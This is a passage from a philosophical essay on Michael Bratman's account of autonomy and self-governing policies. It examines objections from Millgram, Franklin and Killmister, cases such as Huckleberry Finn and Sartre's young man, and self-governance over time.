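2. They link different times in her life. The earlier intention refers forward to a kind of action, and when she later acts, she understands herself as carrying out that intention.
3. On a Lockean view, psychological links of this kind help to make someone the same person at different times.
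4. So self-governing policies help to make the agent one person over time.
5. If an attitude does this, if its content is that certain desires are or are not to count as reasons, and if the agent is satisfied with it, then what it endorses, she endorses.
6. So when a self-governing policy that meets the conditions endorses a desire, the agent endorses that desire.

The second premise, about the agent's ordinary understanding of her life, is the most secure. If the mocked man adopted his policy in January and lets an insult pass in June, he can see himself as keeping to that policy. Bratman says that plans in general produce continuities "in the spirit of broadly Lockean models", and he includes policies about weights in deliberation among these plans. Millgram compares such policies to a spine running through a person's life, because they regulate the more ordinary plans she makes and drops.

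The argument is supposed to end the regress that troubled Frankfurt. A self-governing policy gets its authority from what it does in the agent's life, so no further attitude has to confer it. Because the policy is reflexive, it already includes the agent's endorsement of being guided by it. Satisfaction with the policy needs no further endorsement, because it is only an absence of conflict.

Self-endorsement alone would be a poor stopping point, because a stubborn whim could include a requirement that the agent follow it. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, since a whim does little to hold a life together.

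Gaitán Torres raises a possible circularity in Bratman's view. Bratman treats holding her life together over time as something the agent does. But if her policies are what make her a persisting agent, it seems she must already be one in order to make herself one. Bratman answers by explaining her activity in terms of the policies. They persist, refer to later actions and regularly help to produce them, and all of this can be described without mentioning any contribution by the agent beyond these states. For the agent to sustain her own agency is just for policies with this role to help produce her conduct. This avoids the circularity if the explanation runs only from the policies to the agent's activity. The circularity would return if Bratman later had to say that the agent herself picks which policies count.

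Some philosophers will reject premise 3. Brent (2018), in a review of *Rational and Social Agency*, a collection of essays on Bratman's work, takes Bratman to assume that a person is identical with a system of mental states, and suggests that a person might instead be a physical object that has those states. Franklin says that Bratman disclaims any attempt to reduce the person in this way, but he too thinks it risky to rest one controversial theory on another. If a person is a living animal, her policies do not help make her the same person from year to year. They may still organise her practical life, and a defender could try to base their authority on that. But the argument could then no longer rely on an established theory of identity, and premise 5 would need even more support than it already does.

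### Holding a life together and representing it

Millgram mainly attacks the move from premise 4 to the conclusion. He calls it Bratman's "Master Move" and complains that Bratman offers it as a natural conjecture without really arguing for it. Many things hold something together without having authority to represent it. A cover holds a book together, but the blurb on it may misdescribe the text. The police may hold a state together, but their endorsing something does not make it the state's position. Even when the police and the legislature's official spokesman announce the same thing, only the spokesman represents the state.

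Bratman's account partly answers this, because it requires an attitude with authority both to hold a person together and to concern which desires count as reasons. A book's binding has no such content. But the police do endorse some things and condemn others, so the reply is incomplete. A defender might add that a state has a legislature and a spokesman, each with a better claim to authority than the police, whereas on Bratman's view there is no official inside a person who could outrank her policies, so they have to be compared with her other attitudes. Cravings don't concern what counts as a reason. Second-order desires do, but they may come and go without organising anything. This makes policies a strong candidate, but it doesn't show that any attitude must have the authority Bratman is looking for, and Watson would say that the agent's values have a better claim.

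Franklin raises a similar objection with the unwilling addict, whose desire to inhale cocaine also creates Lockean links between different times in his life, even though he is alienated from that desire. Franklin concludes that creating such links cannot be sufficient to give an attitude authority. Someone might reply that the craving is connected to many other states, and that the addict's mental life as a whole is what represents him. Franklin answers that Bratman gives authority to particular attitudes, and a whole mental life is not an attitude.

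The objection defeats a version of the argument that relies on the links alone. It doesn't refute premise 5 as stated above, since a craving has no content about what is to count as a reason. But it does show that identity over time cannot establish authority by itself. The content and the organising role have to work together, and Millgram says he has not been told why the two together should confer authority.

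### The lifelong daydream

Millgram also offers an apparent direct counterexample. He imagines spending his summer afternoons working out how he would deliberate if he suddenly became rich. Whenever a university fundraiser approached him, he would treat an embarrassing name for the gift as a weighty reason to give. He pictures himself endowing the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. He elaborates this policy year after year, so it contributes a good deal to the continuity of his mental life. He has no rival policy about large fortunes, and if the money arrived, he would probably act on the fantasy out of inertia. Yet he knows it is a daydream and doesn't represent where he stands.

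One can draw two replies from Bratman's work. The first is that the daydream isn't a policy, because a policy is a kind of intention and an intention settles something. A man who really intends to do something if he becomes rich can reasonably be asked how he would do it, and he has some reason to avoid plans that would get in the way. The daydreamer can change the story tomorrow to make a better joke. This reply is not secure, because few people work out the means to something they are sure will never happen, even when they have a genuine intention about it, and Millgram has stipulated that he would act on the fantasy.

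The other reply is that the daydream fails the transparency condition. Its content is about how to weigh reasons when giving money away, while its function is to amuse the daydreamer on a summer afternoon. He is fully aware of this, as Millgram insists, but Millgram's definition of transparency requires the policy's content to capture its function, and the agent's awareness of the function doesn't meet that requirement. This seems to answer the example as Millgram describes it. But to apply the condition, a judge must be able to tell what a policy is for independently of its content. That is easy enough with a procrastinator or a daydreamer, but there may be little evidence of what a sincere policy is for if it has never yet applied to anything.

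### Policies copied in childhood

Another of Millgram's objections concerns satisfaction. Children pick up policies from their parents, from television and from other children, and we have no reason to expect these sources to agree. Suppose a boy learns from his father to repay every slight, from his teacher to ignore slights, and from his friends to ignore them unless someone is watching. If he later sorts these policies out, we need to know what makes the sorting his. Bratman cannot say that the boy sorts them from his own standpoint, because the boy doesn't yet have policies that could constitute one. If the boy never sorts them out, he won't be satisfied with any of them. Millgram says that policies meeting all the conditions will then be so rare that the kind of autonomy they explain will be too exotic to deserve much philosophical attention.

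A defender can accept that the first sorting is not self-governed. When the boy follows his father's policy he loses a friend, and when he follows his teacher's he keeps one. Over some years his father's policy weakens. He does not have to stand back and choose as an autonomous agent for this to happen, just as he does not have to speak a language already to learn his first one. Bratman's norms of consistency can help explain why conflicts between policies tend not to last, since a person whose policies keep conflicting has trouble carrying out her plans. This account of how a standpoint forms avoids the circle, but it leaves open whether some ways of acquiring policies, such as manipulation, should disqualify them.

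On Bratman's definition, satisfaction is a condition on each policy separately. The boy may grow up with conflicting policies about slights and a settled policy about honesty, and the conflict over slights does not deprive him of authority in matters of honesty. So Millgram is probably right that few people have a fully consistent set of policies, but wrong if he infers that few people have any policy with which they are satisfied.

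Millgram also questions whether satisfaction is desirable. The Romantics thought that a person whose attitudes did not conflict would stop growing. Frankfurt denied this, but in Millgram's view he gave no convincing argument. The Romantic objection counts more against satisfaction as a lifelong ideal than against its use as a test. A man may have a settled standpoint on revenge this year and outgrow it later, although Millgram doubts that Bratman can explain the most radical changes of this kind.

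### Self-government without such policies

De Mello Ribeiro claims that an agent can be autonomous without having policies about how much weight to give her desires. This has some initial plausibility, since many people who seem to run their own lives would be puzzled to hear that they have such policies. Bratman partly accommodates the claim by allowing that what he calls quasi-policies can play a similar role. Franklin gives Bratman's example of an ideal of citizenship, which leads a person to give weight to desires that promote it and to discount desires that go against it. But she has not formed an intention to do so, and if she acts against the ideal, she is not inconsistent in the strong sense that someone who acts against her own policy is.

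Bratman makes a similar concession about value judgements. According to another review of *Rational and Social Agency*, he grants that judging something good can be a way of identifying with a desire, but denies that such a judgement is necessary. Sayre-McCord and Smith had asked him to consider someone who meets all his other conditions but believes that her desire would not survive rational scrutiny. It seems wrong to say that she values its object. According to the review, this case shows only that a negative judgement is incompatible with autonomy. A person may have no judgement either way, as when she cannot say whether a life of public service or one centred on her family would be better. She can still commit herself to one of them and let that commitment determine what will count in later decisions. R. Jay Wallace objects that facts about her talents, interests and emotional needs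 will usually decide the choice. They might if the two lives were exactly tied, but if the lives are not comparable, being a little better suited to one of them need not decide it.

These concessions weaken the objection that self-governing policies are unnecessary, because Bratman offers such policies as one way of achieving self-governance. But they do not remove a tension De Mello Ribeiro sees between the idea that autonomy involves agency extended over time and the idea that it is essentially realised by conforming to the demands of consistency, coherence and stability. For example, a woman might stay committed to her children and her craft for forty years while her policies about time and money contradict one another. Her agency would clearly extend over time, but she would meet the demand of consistency poorly. Someone else might have policies that are consistent and coherent at each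 moment, but replace them all every spring, whenever new information gives him an excuse. He would break no reasonable rule of stability, but little would connect one year of his life with the next.

Bratman can plausibly say that the woman governs herself less fully than she would if her policies agreed, and that the man governs himself at each time but less fully over the years. But if policies have authority because they hold a life together, then whatever has held the woman's life together should have some authority too, whether or not it meets the demands of rational planning. In her case that may be love, habit, or a sense of what she owes people. These have given her life at least as much continuity as her policies have, so to deny them any authority, Bratman would have to show that they lack the right kind of content.

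## What do its inner conflicts show?

Love, habit and policy usually lead a person to do the same things, and when they do, her conduct doesn't show which of them determines it. Suppose a teacher's policy is to ignore how much she likes her pupils when she marks their essays. If one of her favourites hands in an excellent essay and she gives it a high mark, both her policy and her wish to please him support that mark. A judge would learn much more from how she marked a poor essay by the same boy, because her policy and her wish would then favour different marks.

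### Would she have done the same anyway?

If no poor essay turns up, the judge can still ask what mark the teacher would have given the boy if she had disliked him. The general test is whether the agent would still act the same way if the desire favored the opposite action. If the teacher would have given him a lower mark, her feelings helped determine the mark, whatever she believes. If she would have given the same mark, that is some evidence that her policy governs her marking. In her case, the judge could try something similar by covering the names and asking her to mark the pile again after the summer.

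The question is useful only for desires that the agent's policies exclude or discount. The teacher may also have a policy of teaching novels that she enjoys herself. If she stopped enjoying Dickens, she would stop teaching him, and this would follow from her policy rather than violate it.

The judge also has to specify how strong the opposing desire is. Most people's policies would give way to a strong enough desire. If the boy were the teacher's own son and a scholarship depended on the mark, she might well cheat, but that wouldn't be a good reason to conclude that her policy does nothing when she marks other people's children. It makes more sense to ask first whether her policy holds against desires as strong as those she ordinarily has, and then how much stronger a desire it could withstand.

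Passing the test can mislead too. Suppose the teacher read one page of the excellent essay and gave it a high mark out of fondness for the boy. Had she disliked him, she would have remembered her policy, read the whole essay and given the same mark. But the policy played no part in the mark she actually gave, so it wasn't effective in Bratman's sense. Or suppose a colleague checks a sample of her marks and she is afraid of looking unfair. Then fear would have kept the mark the same, and the judge would have to imagine the case without the colleague as well.

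Her own answer is weak evidence, since nearly all teachers would predict that they would be fair. Real conflicts are better evidence, although they usually involve other factors too. If the pupil she dislikes also has terrible handwriting, for example, it may be hard to tell which of the two influenced her.

### What it means when one side wins

Two desires can conflict in an agent that has no policies. A dog may want the meat in a stranger's hand but also want to keep away from the stranger. Whichever it does, we learn which desire was stronger but nothing about self-governance. The same is true of a man who wants another cigarette but doesn't want to cough in front of his guests, if he has no policy about smoking and no view about which desire he should act on. If he puts the packet away, he may have done so only out of embarrassment and would have smoked with different guests. It is therefore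 a mistake to credit people with self-control just because their more respectable desire won.

When a desire conflicts with a policy, it helps to know whether the desire is outweighed or bracketed, a distinction Killmister draws in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*. Her wish to finish a paper may outweigh her wish to go to the pub, but she still counts the wish to go as some reason to go. If she overhears a jingle for Twinkies, a packaged American cake, and suddenly wants one although she isn't hungry and doesn't like the taste, she may bracket that desire, counting it as no reason at all to eat one.

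The teacher's policy is to set aside her fondness for the boy when she marks his work. If she gives his poor essay the mark it deserves, and does so because of her policy, that is about the best evidence of self-governance there is. If she marks it up out of fondness, her standpoint has failed to direct her on this occasion, but this doesn't show that she never meant the policy or that the lapse reveals what she really wants. What she does next is evidence of whether she meant it, since someone who did is likely to be bothered by the mark and may go back and change it. A higher mark may also not be a lapse. If the boy's mother died that week, the teacher may have made an exception that she would have made for any pupil, including one she disliked.

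Policies can also conflict with each other. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) describes someone who tends to put career ahead of family when at work, and the reverse when at home, as if the person had a "work self" and a "family self". Suppose a woman like this has a self-governing policy behind each tendency. Which policy wins on a given day mostly shows where she was. She may be decisive in both places, so a judge who sees her only at the office could easily conclude that she has a settled standpoint.

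But a judge who sees her in both places could make the opposite mistake and see a conflict where there is none. She may have a single policy of putting work first until six o'clock and her family first after that. The best evidence comes from moments when both concerns arise at once, as when the school rings her office to say that her son has a fever. If she has the single policy, and it covers emergencies, she has a way to decide. If she has two rival policies and nothing that ranks them, neither leaving nor staying will show where she stands.

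A policy can also conflict with a value judgement. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, imagines a man who values both a medical career and time with his family. After much thought, he judges it slightly more valuable to act on his wish for family time, but he pursues medicine. Pugh thinks the man can still be autonomous in doing so, although he would have been more autonomous had he followed what he took to be his strongest reasons. Pugh is amending Ekstrom's theory, on which an autonomous agent sides with whichever preference she thinks it more valuable to have. Pugh requires only that she have sufficient reason for the preference she acts on.

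If the man also has a policy of putting his patients first, Bratman could reach a similar verdict. The policy may express a commitment that a slight difference in value doesn't overturn. But a policy can also override the judgement of someone who is merely going along with it. Millgram's example is an honour code under which teachers must treat a student as innocent until a student board has tried him. A professor may follow this rule in everything he does and says about the case, even though it doesn't represent what he thinks, because he is sure that the student cheated.

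If an agent follows her value judgement over her policy, she may have revised the policy for a good reason, or a passing temptation may have affected her judgement. It is especially hard to tell which when the policy is old and the judgement is new. The value judgement does not always represent the agent, so acting against it is not necessarily weakness.

### Losing a conflict and having no standpoint

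On Bratman's account, having a conflict doesn't in itself count against self-governance. The teacher who badly wants to raise the boy's mark, but doesn't, has governed herself. If she raises it against her policy, she has a standpoint, but it has failed to guide what she did. Suppose a younger colleague has never settled whether his liking for a pupil should count. Some evenings he thinks it should, and other evenings he thinks it shouldn't. When he raises a mark, he isn't acting against his standpoint as she would be, because he has no settled standpoint on marking.

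Both teachers fall short of self-governance, and they may give the same mark. The judge can tell them apart by asking what each would consider the right correction. Of the two teachers, she can say what mark the essay should have had, while he would probably feel just as uneasy about the lower mark as the higher one.

Paul Hughes thinks that ambivalence like the younger teacher's rules out autonomy altogether. In the passage Pugh quotes, Hughes says that no single self directs such a person's action. Pugh replies that someone who has plumped for one of two options can pursue it autonomously, provided he still has good reason to. By plumping, he gives priority to one set of reasons and helps to determine his own will. Pugh adds that doctors do not readily treat a patient's ambivalence about a hard end-of-life decision as a sign that the patient is incompetent to make it.

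On Bratman's account, Pugh seems right about a choice that lasts. If the younger teacher decides one evening that liking won't count, and keeps to that decision, he has a standpoint from then on, even though he could reasonably have decided the other way. He still has no standpoint if he chooses leniency on Monday and severity on Tuesday. Someone may therefore lack a standpoint on one question, or for a few months, and otherwise govern himself well.

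In weakness of will, or akrasia, a person usually loses an inner conflict by acting against her own considered judgement about what to do. She may decide to eat a Twinkie although she thinks she has no reason to or, as Killmister also allows, decide not to and then find herself eating it. Either way, she governs this action less than if she had resisted. But we shouldn't infer that she doesn't know her own view, since we can call her weak-willed only because we know what she thought she should do.

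The person with a work self and a family self is harder to classify. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* treats such cases as a form of akrasia, in which someone acts on a less comprehensive judgement about what is best and against a more comprehensive one. This fits if, at the office, she has a considered view about her life as a whole but ignores it until she gets home. If she has no such view, she has yet to work out what she thinks, which isn't weakness of will.

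### Huckleberry Finn

Huck's considered judgement is that he should turn Jim in. In the novel he sets off in a canoe to do it, meets two armed men who are looking for runaway slaves, and finds he can't. He lets them believe there is smallpox on his raft, and they leave. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly calls this "inverse akrasia". According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, Huck makes bad moral judgements but does the right thing, and most of us think he deserves praise for it.

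*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a group of views that draw support from such cases. According to these views, a person's conduct can reveal what she truly cares about better than her considered judgements do, even if she has never endorsed these cares or doesn't know she has them. They imply that when Huck acts on his sympathy and against his judgement, his action expresses his real self.

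This may be correct about praise but not about self-governance. Huck's sympathy does him credit, but on the river he shows little sign of a standing policy that gives it weight. He puts his failure down to weakness. He then decides that, since doing right and doing wrong feel equally bad, he will in future do whatever comes handiest, which is a policy of a sort but not one that favours helping Jim.

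Later in the novel, he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but then remembers how Jim has treated him and tears it up, believing he will go to hell for it. He resolves to get Jim out of slavery again. He still thinks this is wrong, but he now has a plan, and he made it despite the punishment he expected. This looks considerably more like self-governance than the canoe episode, where he only discovered what he couldn't do.

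*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* argues that Huck's is a case of what Bernard Williams called moral incapacity, rather than akrasia. On this reading, Huck doesn't act on his judgement because his existing moral identity leaves him with no motivation to. The canoe episode would then reveal more about him, since his inability would express his character. We would still need a further argument to show that he governs himself by that character.

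Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that the novel supports Arpaly's lesson, and finds the evidence against it especially clear in the last part of the book. There Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate pretend rescue, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. If concern for Jim governed Huck's conduct, we would expect him to object more than he does. Huck's famous decision to act against his own judgement is only one occasion, and what he does in the following weeks counts as well.

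### The Woody Allen puzzle

When Huck gives up on the letter, he tells himself that wickedness is in his line, given how he grew up. He thinks he ought not to have the attitude he is acting on, but he treats it as part of who he is, and that is partly why he acts on it. Killmister calls this "authentic alienation" and names the puzzle it creates after the neurotic characters in Woody Allen's films.

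Killmister's clearest example is Sally, who is afraid of flying. Sally knows that planes are far safer than the cars she happily drives, but she treats her fear as decisive and drives to her holiday. If she only wants to avoid the distress of the flight, Bratman can say that, like the addict who only arranges when to give in to his craving, she doesn't endorse the fear in the way autonomy requires. But if she sees the fear as an important part of herself and has a policy of treating it as a reason, she seems to meet Bratman's conditions, and he would have to call her choice fully autonomous. Killmister thinks this overlooks the fact that Sally also considers the fear unreasonable by her own standards.

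Killmister's solution is to separate whether an attitude is reasonable from whether it gives the agent a reason to act. Sally's fear meets the second standard but not the first, so she is less autonomous in one respect and more autonomous in another. Killmister argues that both matter because autonomy is government *of* the self as well as *by* the self. An agent who can't get rid of attitudes she rejects fails to uphold her own standards.

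Killmister argues that unreasonable attitudes can persist even after a person sees that they are unreasonable. Her example is a science exhibit called "Sip of Conflict", a drinking fountain mounted in a clean, unused toilet bowl. Visitors agree that there is nothing disgusting about it but still feel disgusted. The exhibit is convincing evidence that such attitudes persist, but it also raises a problem for her view, which implies that merely feeling the disgust makes a visitor less autonomous, even if it plays no further part in his thinking. A visitor who feels it, considers it silly and drinks anyway seems to be governing himself very well. Bratman's position that having a conflict is no failure in itself is more plausible here. Killmister's point is stronger in the case of Sally, who acts on the attitude she criticises.

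Pugh doubts that the verdict on such people has to be mixed. He considers an anorexic patient who calls her desire not to eat irrational but takes it to be part of her real self. She may mean only that other people would call it irrational, while she thinks that keeping her weight low matters more than her health. If so, she disagrees with them about what she has reason to do, and on Pugh's theory she can be autonomous as long as she doesn't hold her beliefs about what is good irrationally. If she means that she herself considers the desire irrational, she seems to think of her real self as something fixed that she has discovered, not something that she shapes by her values. Pugh then asks why it would be good to live by that self, and good enough to compete with staying alive.

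So when someone says "I know it's unreasonable, but that's me", a judge should find out whose standard she has in mind and why being herself counts in favour of the action. That reason could be disturbing. In Plato's story, Leontius wants to look at some corpses, and finally runs up to them and curses his eyes as he lets them look. Killmister suggests that he could be punishing himself by making himself suffer the full effects of a desire he despises, though the obvious reading is that he lost a struggle.

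### Is it better to be wholehearted?

Frankfurt's ideal, wholeheartedness, requires more than the absence of conflict between policies. A wholehearted person is fully resolved about which side he is on in any conflict within himself. According to Frankfurt (2005), because people can step back and supervise their own desires, they lose some of their spontaneity and become liable to ambivalence, insecurity about who they are and a nagging dissatisfaction with themselves.

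A wholehearted person can still have contrary desires. The teacher may long to help her favourite pupil while having no doubt that she shouldn't. The dispute is about people who can't side completely with either of two things they want. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that this state sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. A woman whose father treated her badly and is now dying might want both to be with him and to have nothing to do with him. She could become wholehearted only by ceasing to care about something that matters to her. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* similarly objects that the ideal makes conflict look like a defect of character. It recommends humility instead, which involves thinking of the self as multiple and precarious.

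These arguments make it hard to believe that everyone would be better off wholehearted. They matter less for self-governance, because a person can be ambivalent about her father and still have a settled policy about how to treat him. Her policy might be to visit every Sunday but refuse to pretend that she has forgiven him. If none of her other policies conflicts with this one, she is satisfied with it in Bratman's sense, and she knows what she will do even though she will never be at peace about it.

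Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends wholeheartedness and argues that its critics have not attacked the best version, which he finds in Frankfurt's earlier work. But he agrees with them that Frankfurt left the difference between wholeheartedness and repression unclear. This makes judging harder, because a man who has repressed his doubts may look as resolute as one who has dealt with them. Raising the doubts with him may help, since he should be able to discuss them if he has dealt with them.

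The Romantic objection to satisfaction, that a person without inner conflict stops growing, also applies to wholeheartedness. An essay in The London Magazine traces how the German idea of *Bildung*, or self-formation, came to mean that the self develops by being divided against itself, with Hamlet as the literary model. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Romantics thought that love is the source of all personal development and that an individual can become a unique whole only through love, so they don't seem to have valued division for its own sake.

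A recent version of the worry comes from Agnes Callard's work on aspiration, the process of growing out of one set of values and into another. Payne (2026) explains in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* that aspirants aren't wholehearted, because this process involves working through conflicts between their old values and their new ones. For Frankfurt, loving oneself means loving wholeheartedly whatever one loves. It follows that aspirants don't love themselves, although trying to become a better person looks like a way of loving oneself.

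Aspiration is less of a problem for Bratman. Suppose a man who finds his partner's children tiresome wants to become someone who cares about them. He adopts a policy of giving their wishes a good deal of weight, and keeps to it even when he is bored. His feelings and values are in conflict for years, but his policies need not be. If his policies conflict too, he governs himself less for a time, but becoming someone who cares about the children may be worth that.

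Millgram's doubt about the most radical changes is harder to answer. He argues that on the usual view of agency, someone who is wrong "all the way down" about what matters can't properly respond by deciding to act differently. Any decision she makes from her standpoint will rely on her faulty policies, and the more consistent they are, the less likely one of them is to expose the faults in the others. Bratman's best reply is probably that an agent can be satisfied with her policies while her desires and value judgements oppose them and eventually lead her to change them. Huck's sympathy led him to change when nothing he had learned about right and wrong could. But if a feeling that his standpoint didn't endorse brought about the change, it is hard to see how Huck could have governed that change.

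## Does its self-government hold over time?

Huck decided in a moment to free Jim, but getting him out took weeks. Someone can take a clear stand at one time without governing what he does in the weeks that follow. Philosophers call governing oneself at a time synchronic self-governance, and governing oneself over time diachronic self-governance. "At a time" here means a short interval in which the agent's plans and basic concerns stay the same and she doesn't reconsider them.

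Bratman holds that a person governs herself over a week only if she governs herself at the relevant times during that week. He thinks these self-governed moments must also be connected in the right way.

### Ulysses and Sartre's young man

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. The plan works, but while the Sirens sing he struggles to get free, and only the ropes keep him on board. Bratman counts this as successful self-management over time but not as self-governance over time, because the strategy works by blocking Ulysses's self-governance when it matters most. People do something similar when they hand a friend their car keys before a night out. Judging them only by how the night ended would give them too much credit. It would be more useful to know what they would have done if the friend had gone home early.

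Someone might object that a lapse can be the start of something good. A man who gets drunk and tells his boss what he thinks of the job may end up retraining for work he cares about. Bratman accepts that such cases exist but says the man's self-governance over time begins after the lapse, even if we might loosely date it from the lapse itself.

The other case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in occupied France has to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In Bratman's version, he regards the values at stake as non-comparable, meaning neither is better and they aren't equally good. He decides to stay. Later he reconsiders and decides to fight, although nothing has changed. Each decision fits a value he holds and doesn't think the other outweighs, so he seems to govern himself both times. But by switching in this way, which Bratman calls shuffling,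 he has broken the connection between what he first decided and what he went on to do.

The young man would not have been shuffling if he had left because an aunt had moved in to look after his mother. Keeping to a plan is stubborn when new information gives someone conclusive reason to change it. Plans also have levels, as when Bratman imagines a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still means to get her degree. Her plan to get the degree connects her years at law school. But the switch makes her somewhat less self-governing over those years if she could have stayed with criminal law while governing herself at each point. The young man may likewise have an overall plan to take his duties of loyalty seriously, and it may survive his change of mind. On Bratman's view, keeping that plan contributes to his self-government over time, but he would have governed himself more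 fully if he had also stuck to his decision to stay.

### Acting "together" with oneself

According to Bratman's plan-based model, self-governance over time requires the connections that planning normally creates. If the young man had kept to his decision to stay, he would have looked for work near home on Tuesday because of what he decided on Monday, and he would have ignored news of boats to England. Each day's plans would have referred back to earlier plans and ahead to later ones, and he would have filled in details as he went along.

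Self-governance does not obviously need all this. Bratman first thought of arguing that the function of plans is to settle questions, and that self-governance over time consists in plans doing so. But a critic could reply that a plan has this function only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour it. The young man never thought that about staying at home. Bratman concedes that the argument is inconclusive and turns to his theory of how people act together.

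Other philosophers have compared a person's decisions at different times to a bargain between earlier and later selves. Bratman thinks this can't be right, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks the deal. He prefers to compare a person over time to people who share an intention, such as two friends painting a house, though he doesn't mean that the person is literally several agents. In his example, someone decides in the morning how to answer certain questions at an evening interview, because she expects to be short of time. Each of his five conditions on shared intention has some counterpart in her case.

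- Interlocking intentions: each friend intends that they paint the house partly by way of the other's intending it, so neither plans to trick the other into it. In the morning, the candidate intends to use her strategy by way of still intending to use it that evening. When evening comes, she intends to use it as a way of following through on her decision.
- Responsiveness and mesh: the friends intend to adjust to each other as they work and to make their detailed plans fit, so that one doesn't sand a door the other has just painted. The candidate intends the answers she drafts in the morning to fit with those she works out later. But the causal influence runs only one way. Her expectations about the evening can affect her morning, but the evening itself cannot.
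- Interdependence: each friend correctly believes that they will both keep the intention only if the other does. The candidate's morning intention depends on her expecting to have it still in the evening. Her evening intention may depend on the morning's, and she may know this, but she might also have thought of the same strategy in the waiting room. Bratman claims only a partial counterpart here.
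- Expected success: the friends believe that if they both keep the intention, the house will get painted. At both times, the candidate believes that if her intention persists she will use the strategy.
- Openness: all of this is out in the open between the friends. The candidate can normally tell, at each stage, what she has decided and whether she is still following it.

The one-way influence doesn't ruin the comparison, because it also occurs between people who act together. The masons who began a cathedral could affect the work of those who finished it generations later, but not the other way round, and we still say they built it together. Since Bratman offers these conditions, too, only as sufficient, a judge who can't find all five counterparts shouldn't conclude that the connections are missing.

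Nefsky and Tenenbaum doubt that the comparison works. If the candidate keeps her intention from morning to evening, she has only one intention, so there aren't two to interlock. Bratman says that the intention persists and that she updates it, so he needs the updated intention to differ enough from the original for the two to count as interlocking. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also argue that the comparison wouldn't show what is wrong with shuffling. A customer who thinks a red shirt and a blue one are equally good asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. She is indecisive, but her point of view hasn't changed, since she thinks throughout that the shirts are equally good. The same would be true if she put the red shirt on hold, went for lunch and came back for the blue one.

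This seems right about shirts, where nothing else depends on the first choice. But the young man's first choice might have led him to take a job and make promises to his mother. If he keeps switching, he won't help her or the Free French much, and then both of his values count against switching again. Repeated shuffling will therefore usually fail by the standards he has at the time, which Nefsky and Tenenbaum could accept. The real disagreement is about a case where he switches once and loses nothing by it. Bratman says only that the switch reduces how far he governs himself over time, and a judge who sees it happen once should give it little weight.

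### One drink

Temptation is a harder test than shuffling. In Bratman's example, a woman knows she will be tempted to drink heavily at a party. In the morning she thinks heavy drinking would be a bad idea and resolves to have only one glass. She knows that her evaluation will change at the party, and that if she then drinks a lot she will regret it later. By nine o'clock she has finished her glass and thinks it would be better to have more.

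If she stops drinking, she acts against her present evaluation, which normally counts as failing to govern oneself. If she carries on, she breaks the connection with her plan. It looks as if she can't govern herself over the evening whatever she does. Yet most people would think keeping such a resolution is one of the clearest examples of governing oneself.

She might have avoided the problem by betting a friend that she would stop at one, which would have given her a new reason to stop. But people also resist temptation without a bet. She might reason that her evaluation differs from those she had this morning and will have tomorrow, and bring it into line with them. But at the party she thinks those other evaluations are mistaken. This reasoning would also not help the young man, whose evaluation never changes.

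Another possibility is that her resolution expresses where she stands and her present evaluation doesn't. Bratman has some sympathy with this, but says we need to know what gives the resolution priority. He thinks it must be a further end, something she cares about for its own sake and that favours following through. An end of being steadfast would give the resolution priority, but she could fairly ask why it matters whether tonight's conduct matches this morning's decision. Someone might sensibly want her earlier efforts not to have been in vain, but this woman has made no efforts since breakfast that another drink would waste.

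Bratman proposes that the agent has the end of governing herself over time. This end favours more than consistency between her attitudes, and he thinks it is plausibly worth wanting. It doesn't require her to govern herself as much as possible, a requirement that would count against taking naps. It applies only when she is already carrying out a plan and her standpoint, including this end, would support continuing.

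He argues for this by inference to the best explanation, and he allows that the end may be implicit. This could be a problem for a judge whose only evidence that the woman cares about governing herself over time is that she stopped at one glass, because the judge can't then use that concern to explain why she stopped. The judge would need other evidence of it, perhaps how the woman talks about people who never finish what they start, or that she keeps small resolutions when nobody would notice if she broke them.

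### How much the end has to weigh

Suppose that, leaving aside the aim of governing herself over time, everything the woman cares about at nine o'clock gives more drinking a score of 6 and stopping a score of 4 (the numbers are invented). Because she made a resolution this morning, that aim can add weight to stopping. If it is worth 1 to her, stopping scores 5 and her standpoint still favours another drink. If it is worth 3, stopping scores 7 and her standpoint shifts. In this example, the aim has to be worth more than 2 to shift her standpoint.

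Bratman thinks that when her standpoint shifts, her evaluation can shift with it, because she evaluates her options by what matters to her. So the woman for whom the end is worth 3 can come to think that stopping is better, instead of stopping while still thinking that she ought to drink. She then governs herself both at nine o'clock and over the day. If the end is worth only 1 and she drinks, she may be governing herself at nine o'clock but not over the day. If she stops anyway because her sister is glaring at her, she is more like Ulysses.

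The resolution matters here because without it she would have no plan to follow through on, the 3 wouldn't count, and, with the same concerns, she would have another glass. The end applies only if her standpoint would support stopping once it included that end. We can check this condition without first knowing what she does, by working out whether 4 plus 3 is more than 6. The condition would be viciously circular only if the weight of the end itself depended on the outcome.

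Sums like these don't work for Sartre's young man, because his options are non-comparable, not tied. If staying and fighting were tied at 5 each, an end worth 1 would make staying better. But if he learned that staying would also let him help a neighbour, he would have one more reason to stay, and staying might still not be better than fighting. The end of governing himself over time may also give him a reason to stay without making staying better. It can still support keeping to his decision, because his standpoint already permits him to stay and staying would connect what he does with what he decided. So we should ask whether he could keep to his decision without going against what he values, not whether the end makes staying better.

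### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton has a simpler account of how people resist temptation, in which the point of a resolution is to avoid the re-evaluation that temptation would prompt (Ferrero 2022, *Agency and time*). On Bratman's account, the woman at the party can think again and still resist, because she sees that her present preference is temporary and doesn't represent where she stands over time.

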